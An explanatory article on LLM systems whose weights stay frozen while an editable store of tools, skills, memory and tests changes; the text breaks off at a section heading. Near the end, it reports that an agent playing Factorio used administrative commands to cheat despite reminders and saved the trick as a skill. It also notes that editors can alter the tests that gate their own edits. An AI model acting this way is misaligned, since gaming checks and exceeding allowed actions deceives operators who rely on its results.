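# LLM systems with frozen weights and an editable store of tools, skills and memory

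## How a system can change while its model stays the same

A large language model (LLM) continues a piece of text one word or word fragment (a token) at a time. Its output depends partly on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Organisations that use such a model surround it with software that supplies it with text, runs code for it and saves notes between tasks. While the system is in use, its weights usually stay frozen, meaning that nobody changes them. The system's behaviour can still change a good deal, because people or programs can edit the tools, instructions, notes and tests around the model. This persistent, editable material outside the weights is the store.

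Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an LLM system on a cloud platform that reads raw production logs and computes routine figures from them, such as p95 latency, the response time that 95% of requests stay under. The system works until an update to the logging software renames a field or wraps some values in an extra layer of structure, and the next day it fails. The arithmetic is the same, but the system depends on a name that no longer exists.

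An engineer could retrain the model on examples of the new format. Lin and colleagues object that this is expensive for such a local mismatch and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities the model already had. A cheaper repair is to save a written note that records the failure and the new field name. This leaves the weights unchanged, but the model has to work out the parsing again on every run, and the note doesn't help if the software fails to retrieve it. Lin and colleagues favour a third option, which is to save a parser, a short program that reads the new format, along with tests that run it on sample logs. The system then calls the parser, which handles the same log the same way each time.

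### The parts of the system

In each call, a model receives text, called the context, and returns text. It has only the context and its weights to work from. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models stateless because they keep no information from one call to the next. For Tuesday's run to benefit from Monday's failure, software has to save a record on Monday and put it into the context on Tuesday.

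An agent is an LLM in a loop. Software sends the model a context, carries out the action named in the model's reply, adds the result to the context, and calls the model again. A tool is executable code or an outside service that the model can call in this way. To call one, the model writes a request, such as the name of a function and the file to apply it to, and the software carries it out. Giving the log agent a parser therefore requires putting the code on the machine and a description of it in the context.

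Memory consists of stored facts, cases and lessons from earlier tasks. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the model loads when a task calls for it. For the log agent, the new name of the field would be a memory, and a page on how to produce the daily latency figures (check the log version, run the parser, report missing values) would be a skill. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent that has to add a feature to a large code repository, run the tests and submit the change. Without a store, one fragile prompt has to hold the repository's structure, its conventions and the state of the work. With a store, memory supplies the project's background, skills supply its conventions, and the surrounding code orders the steps and checks the output. The model may be the same in both cases, but its task is easier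 with the store.

The harness is all the code and text around the model. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it as three procedures: one builds the context, one executes the model's actions and records the results, and one determines when to stop. On this definition, an agent is a model plus a harness. The store is the part of the harness that lasts between tasks and can be edited.

### Why the same weights give different behaviour

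*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) starts from the expression $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to its possible outputs when the context is $c$. These probabilities depend on both $\theta$ and $c$, so experience can affect later behaviour through either one. If $\theta$ stays fixed and $c$ changes, the probabilities change. Tools add another way for the system to change. If an engineer replaces the code behind a function name, the same request from the model can return a different result, which then enters the next context.

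The clearest demonstration predates today's agents. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), Lewis, Perez and colleagues connected a text generator with 400 million weights to a searchable index of Wikipedia, which supplied relevant passages with each question. After training, they built a second index from an older copy of Wikipedia and listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between the dates of the two copies. They then asked the same trained model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index.

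| Wikipedia index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Swapping the index brought the answers up to date without retraining. The table also shows that roughly three in ten answers were wrong even with the matching index, so correct text in the store doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

The evidence for current agents is messier because researchers mostly swap whole harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a public benchmark of command-line tasks on which one model scores 52.1% with one harness and 57.8% with another, and a separate comparison in which one model's scores span 27.4 points across five harnesses. It also notes that nobody had measured whether swapping the harness changes a score more than rerunning the same harness does. Its own experiments found harness effects for particular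 pairings, but which harness scored higher depended on the model.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which compared three harnesses around each model on 642 coding tasks, found even smaller differences in accuracy. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six pairs of harnesses differed significantly, by 1.7 points. Token use varied more, at least for Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. Its altered harness, which shortened old results once the context began to fill up, produced large gains when space was tight but made little difference when space was ample.

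How much an edit outside the weights matters depends on whether the old setup was limiting what the model could do. A capable model might find the renamed field by inspecting the log, in which case the stored parser mainly saves the system from having to find it again every morning.

### The composite policy

Lin and colleagues describe the whole system with a composite policy:

$$\pi = (\pi_\theta, \pi_S)$$

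A policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, is a rule that assigns actions to situations. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its weights and $\pi_S$ is the store, which Lin and colleagues call the persistent artifact state. An artifact is one addressable item in it. At time $t$ the store has three parts:

$$\pi_{S,t} = \{\mathcal{K}_t, \mathcal{T}_t, \mathcal{V}_t\}$$

The knowledge component, $\mathcal{K}$, consists of data format descriptions, workflows and worked examples. $\mathcal{T}$ contains the tools, each with stated inputs and outputs. The validation component, $\mathcal{V}$, contains the tests and any arrangements for human review. In the log example, the description of the new format goes into $\mathcal{K}$, the parser into $\mathcal{T}$ and the tests on sample logs into $\mathcal{V}$. Because the tests are in the store, whoever can edit the store may also be able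 to edit the checks on those edits.

Change over time then takes one line:

$$(\pi_{\theta,t+1}, \pi_{S,t+1}) \leftarrow F(\pi_{\theta,t}, \pi_{S,t}, \mathrm{Obs}_{1:t})$$

$\mathrm{Obs}_{1:t}$ is the evidence accumulated up to time $t$, such as records of actions, error messages and user feedback. $F$ is whatever turns that evidence into a change. It could be a training run, a script that appends a note after every failure, or an engineer making edits by hand. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, uses nearly the same equation and explicitly describes the case of a frozen model, in which the update leaves the weights unchanged and changes only the stored state.

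*Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes the prevalence of frozen models to the cost and complexity of continual training, and gives a formula for how the two parts combine in a single step. In the notation used so far, it amounts to this:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{k \in L} r(k \mid s)\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s, k)$$

In this formula, $s$ is the situation, $a$ an action, $L$ the current library of skills, and $k$ one skill from it. $r$ is the probability that the retrieval software picks that skill, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the frozen model, with the situation and the skill in its context, then takes the action. As an invented example, suppose the library holds an old parser that never works on the new logs and a new one with which the model succeeds 95% of the time. If retrieval picks the old parser nine times in ten, the system succeeds on 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of runs. If it picks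 the new parser nine times in ten instead, success rises to 85.5%, with the same model and the same two parsers. A good artifact therefore helps only when retrieval puts it in the context.

The pair notation is also useful for experiments. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) changed both parts of a customer-service agent, then ran the final rules with the original weights, and the trained weights with the original skills. Testing only the finished system could not have separated the two contributions.

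### Solving a task and changing the system

Lin and colleagues keep two activities apart. In the solve phase the system works on a task with the store set to read-only. The log agent can look up the format and run the parser, but it cannot rewrite either. Its successes and failures go into the accumulated evidence. In the update phase, which they call the evolve phase, an editor examines that evidence and proposes a change $\Delta_t$. The editor may be a person, a program or a model. A gate, meaning a test or a review, then returns a decision $c_t$, which is 1 for accept and 0 for reject:

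$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t \oplus (c_t \cdot \Delta_t)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ just means "apply the change". When $c_t$ is 0, the system carries on as it was. (This $c_t$ has nothing to do with the context $c$ above; the two notations come from different papers.)

The read-only rule exists for reproducibility. If the parser could change halfway through a report, nobody could tell afterwards which version had produced which figure. Keeping repairs separate from report runs also lets the operator give repairs their own budget and schedule. The operator can wait for several similar failures before making an update, which makes it easier to tell a changed log format from a temporary network fault.

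Many systems run the two phases much closer together. *Memento-Skills* reads a skill, acts on it, receives feedback and writes to the library in a single loop. After a failure, it can revise the skill and immediately retry the same task. It can also run the revised skill against an automatically generated test, and the software restores the old version if the skill fails.

### What training the weights involves

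The alternative to editing the store is to change $\theta$, and a few methods for doing so recur in the research. One of them, supervised fine-tuning, continues a model's training on pairs of inputs and desired outputs, which makes those outputs more probable. For the log agent, each pair would be a log in the new format and a correct analysis of it.

Reinforcement learning does not need example answers, only a way to score attempts, such as a test that passes or fails. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model makes several attempts at one task, and training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If one of four attempts succeeds, and success scores 1 and failure 0, the average is 0.25. In the version that Mirtaheri and colleagues use, the success then counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all four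 fail, every difference from the average is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group.

Self-distillation trains a model to match a version of itself that is given more information. In SDPO, the variant that Mirtaheri and colleagues test, this "teacher" starts as a copy of the model and receives extra text, either a successful attempt at the same task or the feedback on a failed one. Training then moves the model's token probabilities, computed without the extra text, towards the teacher's.

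An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model and trained while the original weights stay frozen. The usual method, LoRA, represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two much thinner tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 32 (the size Mirtaheri and colleagues use) trains about 262,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. An experiment can combine an adapter with GRPO or SDPO, because the adapter determines how many weights change and those methods determine what the training rewards.

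### Where the idea came from

*Continual Learning Exam* traces the problem with changing weights to research from 1989, which showed that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned earlier. Programs that edit their own stored rules date from about the same time. Sumers and colleagues describe Soar, a rule-based system whose designers enabled it in the 1980s to write new rules into its own long-term memory.

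In 2020, Lewis and colleagues supplied the vocabulary for language models, calling the generator's weights parametric memory and the Wikipedia index non-parametric memory. They stressed that people could both read the index and write to it, although their system only read it.

Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, built its own store of skills. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had only query access to its model, GPT-4, and did not fine-tune it. GPT-4 wrote a program for each task, such as crafting a stone shovel. The game ran the program, and the software added any error messages to GPT-4's context for another try. When a separate GPT-4 call judged the task complete, the software saved the program in a skill library, indexed by a description of what it did. For each new task, the software retrieved the five most relevant programs.

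Wang and colleagues then moved the agent to a fresh world and set it four new tasks, with three attempts at each. It completed all 12 attempts with the library and 11 without it, so the library mainly made it faster. Crafting a diamond pickaxe took an average of 19 rounds of prompting with the library and 36 without it. A more suggestive result is that AutoGPT, a different agent, failed all 12 attempts by itself but completed four with Voyager's library. The samples are tiny, but the results show a store built by one agent working in another, which is hard to do with weights.

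The same year, Sumers and colleagues published CoALA, a framework for organizing such systems. It distinguishes working memory, which holds information for the current task, from three kinds of long-term memory: episodic (past events), semantic (facts) and procedural (how to do things). Procedural memory is implicit in the weights and explicit in the agent's code. Sumers and colleagues define learning as any writing to long-term memory, including fine-tuning. They thought storing text was cheaper and quicker than training. They also warned that writing to an agent's code is much riskier than saving facts or events, since it can introduce bugs or "allow an agent to subvert its designers' intentions". Research, they noted, had concentrated on adding to memory and neglected changing and deleting its contents.

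By 2026, according to Zhou and colleagues, engineering effort had generally shifted from weights to prompts and context, and then to the harness. They describe these as layers and add that weights remain important even in the most elaborate systems. Lin and colleagues' formulation belongs to the harness stage. It covers weights and the store with one update rule, counts tests as part of the store, and requires every change to pass a gate.

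The paper also argues that "LLM evolution has to be agentic", meaning that learning during deployment should be directed by an editor that can diagnose failures and choose what to change and when, rather than by a fixed procedure. On this view, deployed systems should improve mainly through explicit, tested artifacts. The paper gives two reasons: no training set can anticipate every renamed field, and privacy rules may forbid an operator from collecting users' data for central retraining, whereas a local store can change immediately.

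Lin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the model could reason for longer instead. They reply that this suits new problems but wastes effort on recurring ones, because the system has to work out the same solution each time. The second is that the weights could be updated continually. They reply that such updates are hard to audit and tend to make the model forget earlier learning, while code and tests can be inspected. The third is that a dedicated editor is too expensive. They accept the short-term expense but expect the benefits to outweigh it over a long deployment, citing experiments with A-Evolve, their own implementation. Their update rule allows changes to the weights, but their classification of existing methods lists only knowledge, tools and tests as what agentic evolution changes.

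## Deciding what counts as weights and what counts as state

To use the pair $(\pi_\theta, \pi_S)$ on a real system, an operator has to assign every component to one side or the other. Suppose the log agent has been running for a few months. By now it has a hosted model, a system prompt (standing instructions that the software puts at the start of every context), a folder of notes and parsers, a search index over the notes, a test suite, and perhaps an adapter that a colleague trained in the spring. An inventory lists every component that can alter what the system does. Three questions settle most entries:

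1. Does the component last between tasks? If it doesn't, it belongs to the context of a single run.
2. Can someone change it without training?
3. How does it affect behaviour: as text in the model's input, through a tool, or as numbers inside the model's computation?

The parser belongs to the store because it persists, an engineer can edit it, and it works as a tool. The model's parameters also persist, but they normally change only through training and are part of the model's computation, so they count as weights.

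The second question is not enough on its own. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model with 27 billion weights edit itself between tasks in a text-based household simulation. The agent found that about a third of its practice steps ended at the token limit before it had chosen an action. It traced the problem to a direction in its internal activations, rewrote one table of weights along that direction, and kept the edit after testing it on reserved tasks. It then completed 45.2% of episodes on held-out tasks, against 41.6% for the unedited model. The edit involved no training, but it belongs with the weights because it acts inside the computation on every call.

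### The hard cases

| Component | Lasts between tasks? | Changes without training? | Acts through | List it under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | Yes | Input | Store |
| Running conversation | Only if saved | Yes | Input | Context, or store once saved |
| Saved attention cache | Yes | Yes, by recomputing it | Computation | Copy of a text, tied to one model |
| Trained soft prompt | Yes | No | Computation | Weights |
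| Library of adapters | Yes | Only the choice of adapter | Computation | Adapters in weights, index in store |
| Trained retriever | Yes | No | Input, by choosing text | Another model's weights |
| Tool that is a model | Yes | Only by swapping it | Tools | Store, with its own weights noted |
| Tests the solver never reads | Yes | Yes | Nothing directly | Store |
| Hosted model | Not guaranteed | Only the provider can change it | Computation | Weights outside the operator's control |

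Users rarely see a system prompt and may mistake its effects for the model's character. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, asking for shorter answers. Together with other prompt changes, the line made the agent's coding worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests were too narrow to detect the 3% drop in quality.

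A running conversation is context, but it becomes state once software saves it for someone to resume, so any program that trims the saved copy is editing state. In March, for example, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful, though Willison (2026) wrote that "the models themselves were not to blame."

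As a model processes a text, each attention layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. Software stores these vectors in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. *LMCache* (2025) describes software that saves such caches to disk and moves them between machines. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) treats the cache as a persistent, shareable form of knowledge. For an inventory, though, an ordinary cache is a compiled copy of a text. To change it, an operator edits the text and has the model process it again. The cached vectors also depend on the weights that produced them, so a new model normally needs a new cache, although *An Internet for the KV Cache* cites research on reusing caches between models.

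A trained cache can have the same format as an ordinary one and still belong with the weights. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) kept Qwen3-8B frozen and trained a small set of key and value vectors for each document, so that the model with those vectors answered as it would with the document in its context. They stored these caches on disk and loaded them per question, like notes, but the caches didn't combine as notes do. On 400 five-way multiple-choice questions about 20 fictional patients, separately trained caches scored 73.6% when only the right patient's cache was loaded and 26.0%, close to guessing, when all 20 were loaded. Caches trained in one another's presence scored 79.0% with only the right one loaded and 77.8% with all 20. An operator therefore can't assume that a separately trained cache will work beside the existing ones.

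A soft prompt, a short sequence of trained vectors placed before the vectors of the text, is the hardest item in the table to classify. It enters the model where the input does, but it counts as weights because nobody can read it or correct a line of it.

For an adapter library, the inventory should list the adapters separately from the record of which adapter serves each skill. In *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a router matches each request to a skill, and the software loads the adapter approved for that skill. The adapters are trained weights, while the record is ordinary state that an operator can change without training anything.

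The retriever and the model behind a tool have their own weights, separate from those of the acting model, the one choosing the system's actions. Retraining the retriever can change which notes enter the context, even if the stored notes and the acting model stay the same. If the log agent calls a small model to classify log lines, a new version of that classifier can change the report, even though the call looks like any other function call. An inventory therefore needs to identify which model each set of weights belongs to.

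Tests that the solving model never reads don't directly affect the current task, but they affect later tasks by determining which edits the system keeps. Two systems with the same model, notes and tools but different tests will behave alike at first, and may behave differently once they have kept different edits.

### A model that changes without notice

An operator who rents a model can't confirm that its weights are frozen. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where providers serve a model) for more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. These probabilities vary even when nobody has changed anything, so the method compares averages over 24 samples with the endpoint's usual variation.

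The method flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which a user might expect to be more stable. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change. The method can't distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or new serving software. Two providers declined to give details and two didn't reply, so there is no confirmation that any of the 37 suspected changes came from retraining a model.

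Checking one endpoint for a year costs an estimated $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. The endpoint must return probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method for the rest. It finds inputs for which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the output, then monitors the answers to those inputs. An operator who needs certainty can run a downloaded model and keep the files.

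### Rival ways to divide the system

Researchers draw the boundaries in different places, partly because they want to classify methods, while an operator wants to keep track of a machine. Lin and colleagues emphasize artifacts that people can inspect and edit. They classify Titans, a design with a neural memory that updates its own numbers while the model reads, as parametric, on the weights side, because its updates are as opaque as other changes to weights. By the same reasoning, a trained cache belongs there too.

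*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as $a_i = (m_i, h_i)$, where $m_i$ is the backbone (the model) and $h_i$ is the harness, which includes memory, tools, skills, prompts and workflows. Changing either one changes the agent. Two agents with the same backbone are therefore different if their harnesses give them different roles, and a test score applies to the backbone and harness together. A model used as a tool is a second agent, with its own $m$ and $h$, if it interacts autonomously, but a classifier that only answers calls fits better in the first agent's harness.

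Papers differ more on where the test suite belongs. Lin and colleagues include it in their store. Zong and colleagues treat feedback as part of the environment, meaning everything outside the agents, and assign the evaluation of updates to a separate evolution mechanism. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also splits a system into models and harness, and makes the criterion for accepting a change a setting of the update procedure. An operator who tracked only the model and harness, as these last two papers define them, could miss that somebody had loosened a test.

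*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer division into four parts, $(M_t, C_t, T_t, W_t)$. $M$ is the model's parameters. $C$, the "cognitive resources", holds text such as prompts, memories and written workflows. $T$ holds tools and other executable capabilities. $W$ is the architecture, including the rules by which the system modifies itself and programs that control the order of steps. A written recipe for the daily latency report belongs to $C$, but a program that enforces the same steps belongs to $W$. A skill that combines instructions with a script would have to be split between $C$ and $T$. Tracking the parts separately is useful for review because they carry different risks, such as a note that misleads the model or a script that deletes files.

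Their criterion for a change to the model is less convincing. They require gradient computation, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, but Fan and colleagues' agent changed its weights without it. They also say that nobody can precisely roll back a change to weights, but anyone who kept the old file can do so, although removing one lesson is hard after later training has built on it. Changing weights can damage earlier abilities, but *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) notes that updating the harness around a frozen model can too.

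ENGRAM uses the narrowest rule. In their comparison of methods, Yang and colleagues record a change to weights only when training updates the acting model, so training a memory controller or a skill router doesn't count. This suits their aim of studying when experience can move from memory into that model. But under this rule a system's weights can count as unchanged even when a newly trained retriever changes what its model reads. Yang and colleagues also exclude fixed factual collections from "memory". That would exclude the Wikipedia index of Lewis and colleagues, even though swapping it changed most of the answers about world leaders.

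For day-to-day work, the most practical starting point is Lin and colleagues' two parts, plus a separate list of every model other than the acting one.

### Prime Agent's typed store

Prime Agent, an open-source harness, has much of this inventory built in. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness's state into four levels. L0 is the weights, which stay fixed, and L1 is the active context. L2 consists of a running Python session and subagents, which are further model sessions that the main one starts. L3 is what the software keeps on disk. L2 includes things that are neither context nor store, such as a variable that survives many model calls but that the model sees only when code prints it into the context.

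The editable entries in L3 come in four types:

- Prompt notes hold instructions about behaviour.
- Memories hold facts.
- Skills hold executable procedures.
- Subagent specifications hold reusable roles or ways of dividing work.

Prime Intellect's announcement, *Prime Agent*, represents this state as $H = (\rho, G, K, M)$, where $\rho$ is the prompt, $G$ the subagents, $K$ the skills and $M$ the memory. The agent can create, read, update and delete entries of every type. An entry belongs to one session unless the agent explicitly asks for a global one, which later sessions can also use.

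The `/refine` command starts a background model call that reads the session record and proposes the smallest relevant edit. The software applies the edit between turns, records its trigger and intended effect, and rebuilds the system prompt. It keeps a history of edits, so a user can reverse a bad update by its ID. Refinement can add to the base system prompt but can't change its existing text. Because edits can take effect in the middle of a task, which Lin and colleagues' read-only rule forbids, the date alone may not identify which version of the store was used for a given answer. The append-only session log helps identify it, and also records any switch to another model.

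The types help only if each entry is filed under the right one. Prime Intellect's example saves "retry three times before failing" as a memory, although it is an instruction. There is also no type for tests; the user supplies the completion check as an option when starting a run. A valid entry can still be bad. In the factory-building game Factorio, the agent found administrative commands that put resources directly into its machines. It used them despite regular reminders not to cheat, then saved the trick as a skill. Rollback can remove such a skill, but only after somebody notices it.

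### A manifest for one day

A manifest is a file that identifies the exact version of everything in the inventory. Claude Code's troubles in spring 2026 show why it needs to record more than the model's name. Besides the two faults described above, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, from high to medium on 4 March. It reversed this on 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. The three changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic says that together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. InfoQ reports that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public.

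Existing tools record some of what is needed to identify a system. Karten and colleagues' evaluation configurations record the model and provider settings together with the tool interfaces, the rules for shortening context and refining the store, the completion checks and the resource limits. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, can save a snapshot of the conversation, the agent's stored values and any state held by the model's provider. In its Python example, the developer has to add the system prompt to the default selection, so a default snapshot may not be enough to identify the system.

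The invented manifest below describes the log agent on one day. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

```yaml
system: log-latency-agent
run_started: 2026-11-18 06:00 UTC

acting_model:
  version: example-model-2026-09-30
  weights_hash: unavailable (hosted)
  adapter: none
  last_probe: 2026-11-18 05:00 UTC, no shift detected
  reasoning_effort: high
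  temperature: 0.2

other_models:
  note_retriever: v3, weights hash 91ce07
  line_classifier_tool: v1.4, weights hash 07ab52

harness:
  build: 2.8.1
  base_prompt_hash: 5d20f4
  context_rule: summarise above 80,000 tokens
  edits_during_run: forbidden

store:
  version: 318
  previous_version: 317
  last_change: parser for nested log fields
  notes_index: built from version 318
  skill: daily-latency v6
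  tool: parse_log v9
  tests: parser-suite v11, hash c3e81a

session:
  resumed_conversation: none
  saved_caches: none

environment:
  log_format: 4.2
  permissions: read logs, write reports
```

The software should write this file itself at the start of each run and attach its hash to the report. If the latency figures look wrong on 19 November, an engineer can compare the two days' manifests before anyone proposes a repair. The manifest includes the log format because that may be the only line that differs. If no line differs, the hosted model may still have changed, because the probe can miss a change and there is no hash of the model's weights to compare.

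## Deciding whether a change belongs in the store or in the weights

When an engineer has found out why the log agent fails, or that it has never been good at some part of its job, the repair can go into the store or into the weights. Access often decides which, because operators who rent a model can rarely train it. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) lists this among the practical reasons for editing the harness, along with the expense of retraining and the ease of inspecting text and code and comparing their versions. If the engineer can change either the store or the weights, the choice depends on whether the frozen model could already do the task with better text or tools.

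### What a store edit can reach

*Memento-Skills* starts from the premise that if the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come from the input. In its formula, given earlier, the system's behaviour is an average of the frozen model's responses to the stored items, or cases, weighted by how often retrieval picks each one. This also limits what stored text can achieve.

Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time with case A in its context and 90% of the time with case B. If retrieval picks each case half the time, the system succeeds on 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 90% = 55% of runs. Deleting case A raises this to 90% without any new knowledge or training.

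Once retrieval always picks the best stored case, improving retrieval further can't help, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. Someone would then have to write a better case. But if no text that fits in the context gets the model above 93%, no edit to the stored text will get the system above 93% either, because stored text can only elicit responses the model can already give.

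Nobody can compute this ceiling for a real model because there are too many texts to try. An engineer can estimate it roughly by writing the best note they can, pasting it directly into the context and running the task a few dozen times. If the success rate rises sharply, the model was already capable and the store or its retrieval was at fault. If the model still fails with the method spelled out, more notes are unlikely to help, though a different note might still work.

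The limit does not apply to a new tool, because the formula gives the probability that the model takes an action, not what the action accomplishes. Suppose the log agent has to find the 95th percentile of 50,000 response times by reading them. No note will make it reliable at this. Once the store contains a function that sorts the numbers and picks the right one, the model only has to write the names of the function and the file, which it could already do. The weights and the range of things the model can write are unchanged, but one of those things now produces the correct percentile. From then on, the limit is how often the model calls the tool.

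Repeated attempts can also get past this limit. If a model succeeds on 20% of independent attempts at a task, software that runs it five times and keeps any answer that passes a reliable test will succeed about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Both methods need code, so an editor who may only change prompts can't use them. In *Beyond Weight Updates*, Chen (2026) argues that an automatic editor needs permission to add code when a capability requires a new tool, and that this raises questions of safety and review.

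### What a prompt can do inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and theorists have asked which behaviours a prompt can bring out of a transformer with fixed weights. Their answers seem to conflict at first.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, looked at the attention layers. For each token $i$, an attention head computes a set of weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and mixes information from the other tokens $j$ in those proportions. A prefix is a set of trained vectors placed before the text in every layer. It can do whatever a text prompt can do and more, so its limits are also limits on text. If the prefix is a single vector at position 0, the weights on the rest of the text become

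$$A^{\text{prefix}}_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\bigl(1 - A^{\text{prefix}}_{i0}\bigr)$$

The prefix receives some of the attention, which scales down the rest by the same factor. If a head gives three words the attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix gets half of the attention, their weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much as the second, whatever the prefix contains. The layer's output is a blend of its old output and a vector that depends only on the prefix. Training can change the matrices the head uses to compute these weights, so it can make the second word count for more than the first.

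Petrov and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a small transformer that had learned only to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning got it to sort in descending order, but a prefix did not, because the model kept attending to the smallest numbers first. Prefixes did work when they steered the model towards a task from its original training or combined skills from that training. On this account, prompts can elicit and recombine existing skills, but new attention patterns need training. The equation is exact only while the vectors entering the layer stay the same, as they do in the first layer. The prefix has altered them by the second layer, so it can do more in a deep model, and Petrov and colleagues claim in their abstract only that prefixes are "potentially less expressive" than full fine-tuning.

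Four months later, the same three researchers proved what sounds like the opposite. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) showed that a transformer with fixed weights can approximate sequence-to-sequence functions in general, given a suitable prefix. A survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), adds that a single attention head is enough for any continuous function if the depth grows in proportion to sequence length. For ordinary text prompts, *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that prompting is Turing-complete: there is a single finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt.

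The conflict mostly disappears because these theorems say only that a suitable transformer exists, one that works like a computer with the prompt as its program. An operator has a particular transformer that somebody else trained to predict text, and nothing guarantees that it is suitable. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) had already proved that a strong enough transformer with the right prompt can approximate any function in a broad class. It also constructed datasets that no prompt of any length can make a given single-layer transformer memorize.

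Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a trained network as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with a range of expectations learned from its training data and narrows them as it processes input. A prompt is evidence about which task the model has been given. It can raise the probability of a task that the training data made possible, but it can't raise a probability of zero. They conclude that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by changing the weights.

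Evidence on how much a model can learn from a prompt is also mixed. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) argues that a base model can approximate the outputs of its fine-tuned version when the prompt contains examples from the fine-tuning data. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that a given transformer can take only a limited amount of new information from a prompt, however long the prompt is. A store can therefore replace some training, but not an unlimited amount.

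### From a possible prompt to a usable one

A working prompt may exist but be hard to find. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, studied prompts made of ordinary text, the kind a store contains. They proved that deciding whether a given transformer has a working prompt of reasonable length for a given task is NP-complete, even when the task is a single question with a single answer. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no efficient general method of finding them is known. The proof covers the worst case, and people find useful prompts every day, but it means that a failed search is weak evidence that no working prompt exists.

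For some tasks, no prompt can make a frozen model give the required answers, as a simple count shows. If the vocabulary has ten tokens and the prompt, question and answer are one token each, there are ten billion ways to assign answers to the ten possible questions, but only ten prompts to choose among them. Yu and colleagues extend this kind of argument to longer texts. Prompts much shorter than the required output can't produce every output. With extremely long prompts, the model's answer comes to depend on the prompt and hardly at all on the question. They advise keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's.

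They also ask when a prompt that works on a sample of tasks will work on others. For a prompt of at most $L$ tokens, a vocabulary of size $T$ and $N$ sample tasks, the gap between the success rate on the sample and the true rate is, with probability $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{8L\ln(T+1)}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For a 100-token note and a vocabulary of 100,000, keeping the gap within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 945,000 tasks, which is more than anyone has. It takes so many because the guarantee has to cover every note the editor might have picked after looking at the sample. If the editor chooses a note before testing it on fresh tasks, a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires only about 185. This is the reason to use held-out tasks, which the editor never sees.

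An operator can draw few firm conclusions about a particular model from theory, and training sometimes works better even when the lesson fits easily into a prompt. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's reflections on its mistakes raised its success on general assistant tasks by 10.3 points more when trained into small adapters than when placed in the context as text. The practical question is what evidence an operator can collect before choosing.

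### Reading the choice off the failures

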